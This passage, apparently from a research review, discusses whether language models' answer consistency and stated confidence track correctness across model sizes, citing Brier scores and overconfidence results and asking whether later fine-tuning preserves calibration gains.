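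None of these experiments trained a leading model of 2026, and the largest models in them were Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who prompted three frontier models to hedge faithfully. These models were less faithful than the trained small ones, although they answered 69% to 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for the trained Llama and 57% for the trained Qwen3 8B. Greater knowledge evidently did not make their wording match the consistency of their answers. However, the comparison favors the small models, which were trained on questions from the same ten tasks.

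It is less clear whether consistency becomes a better or worse guide as models grow. Yax and colleagues point out that a more competent model is more often right when it is consistent, while Tan and colleagues found that the remaining errors in larger models are more often consistent. These findings are compatible, because a confident answer from a large model can deserve more trust on average even if confidence is less useful for finding the model's mistakes.

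Liu and colleagues report Brier scores that compare each model's measured consistency with whether its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.15, far better than the 0.33 of the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. But Gemini was right 78% of the time, and a forecaster that stated 78% for every answer would have scored 0.17. GPT-5 scored 0.19, and the same kind of constant forecast would have scored 0.21. For both models, consistency therefore predicted correctness only slightly better than the model's overall accuracy did. If training on consistency had the same effect in these models as in the smaller ones, it would teach them to report a signal that contains limited information about their errors.

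The trend with model size is more encouraging for stated confidence. Huang and colleagues had a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 series rate their own answers, and the smaller model was usually more confident. All six models tended to be overconfident. When Llama 3.1 70B gave 80% confidence on CRAG, it was right 33% of the time.

### Further training

Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once, and later rounds may undo what it learned about its confidence, much as reinforcement learning weakened GPT-4's calibration. Yax et al., Steyvers et al. and Tjandra et al. all tested their models right after the confidence training, so their results don't show how long the gains would last.

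Further training would probably make a learned record of which topics a model gets right out of date, because it changes what the model can answer. A learned habit of gauging consistency is more likely to survive, since it depends on the model's current state and not on its past results. One could test this by giving the model another round of ordinary fine-tuning and then asking it the same held-out questions.
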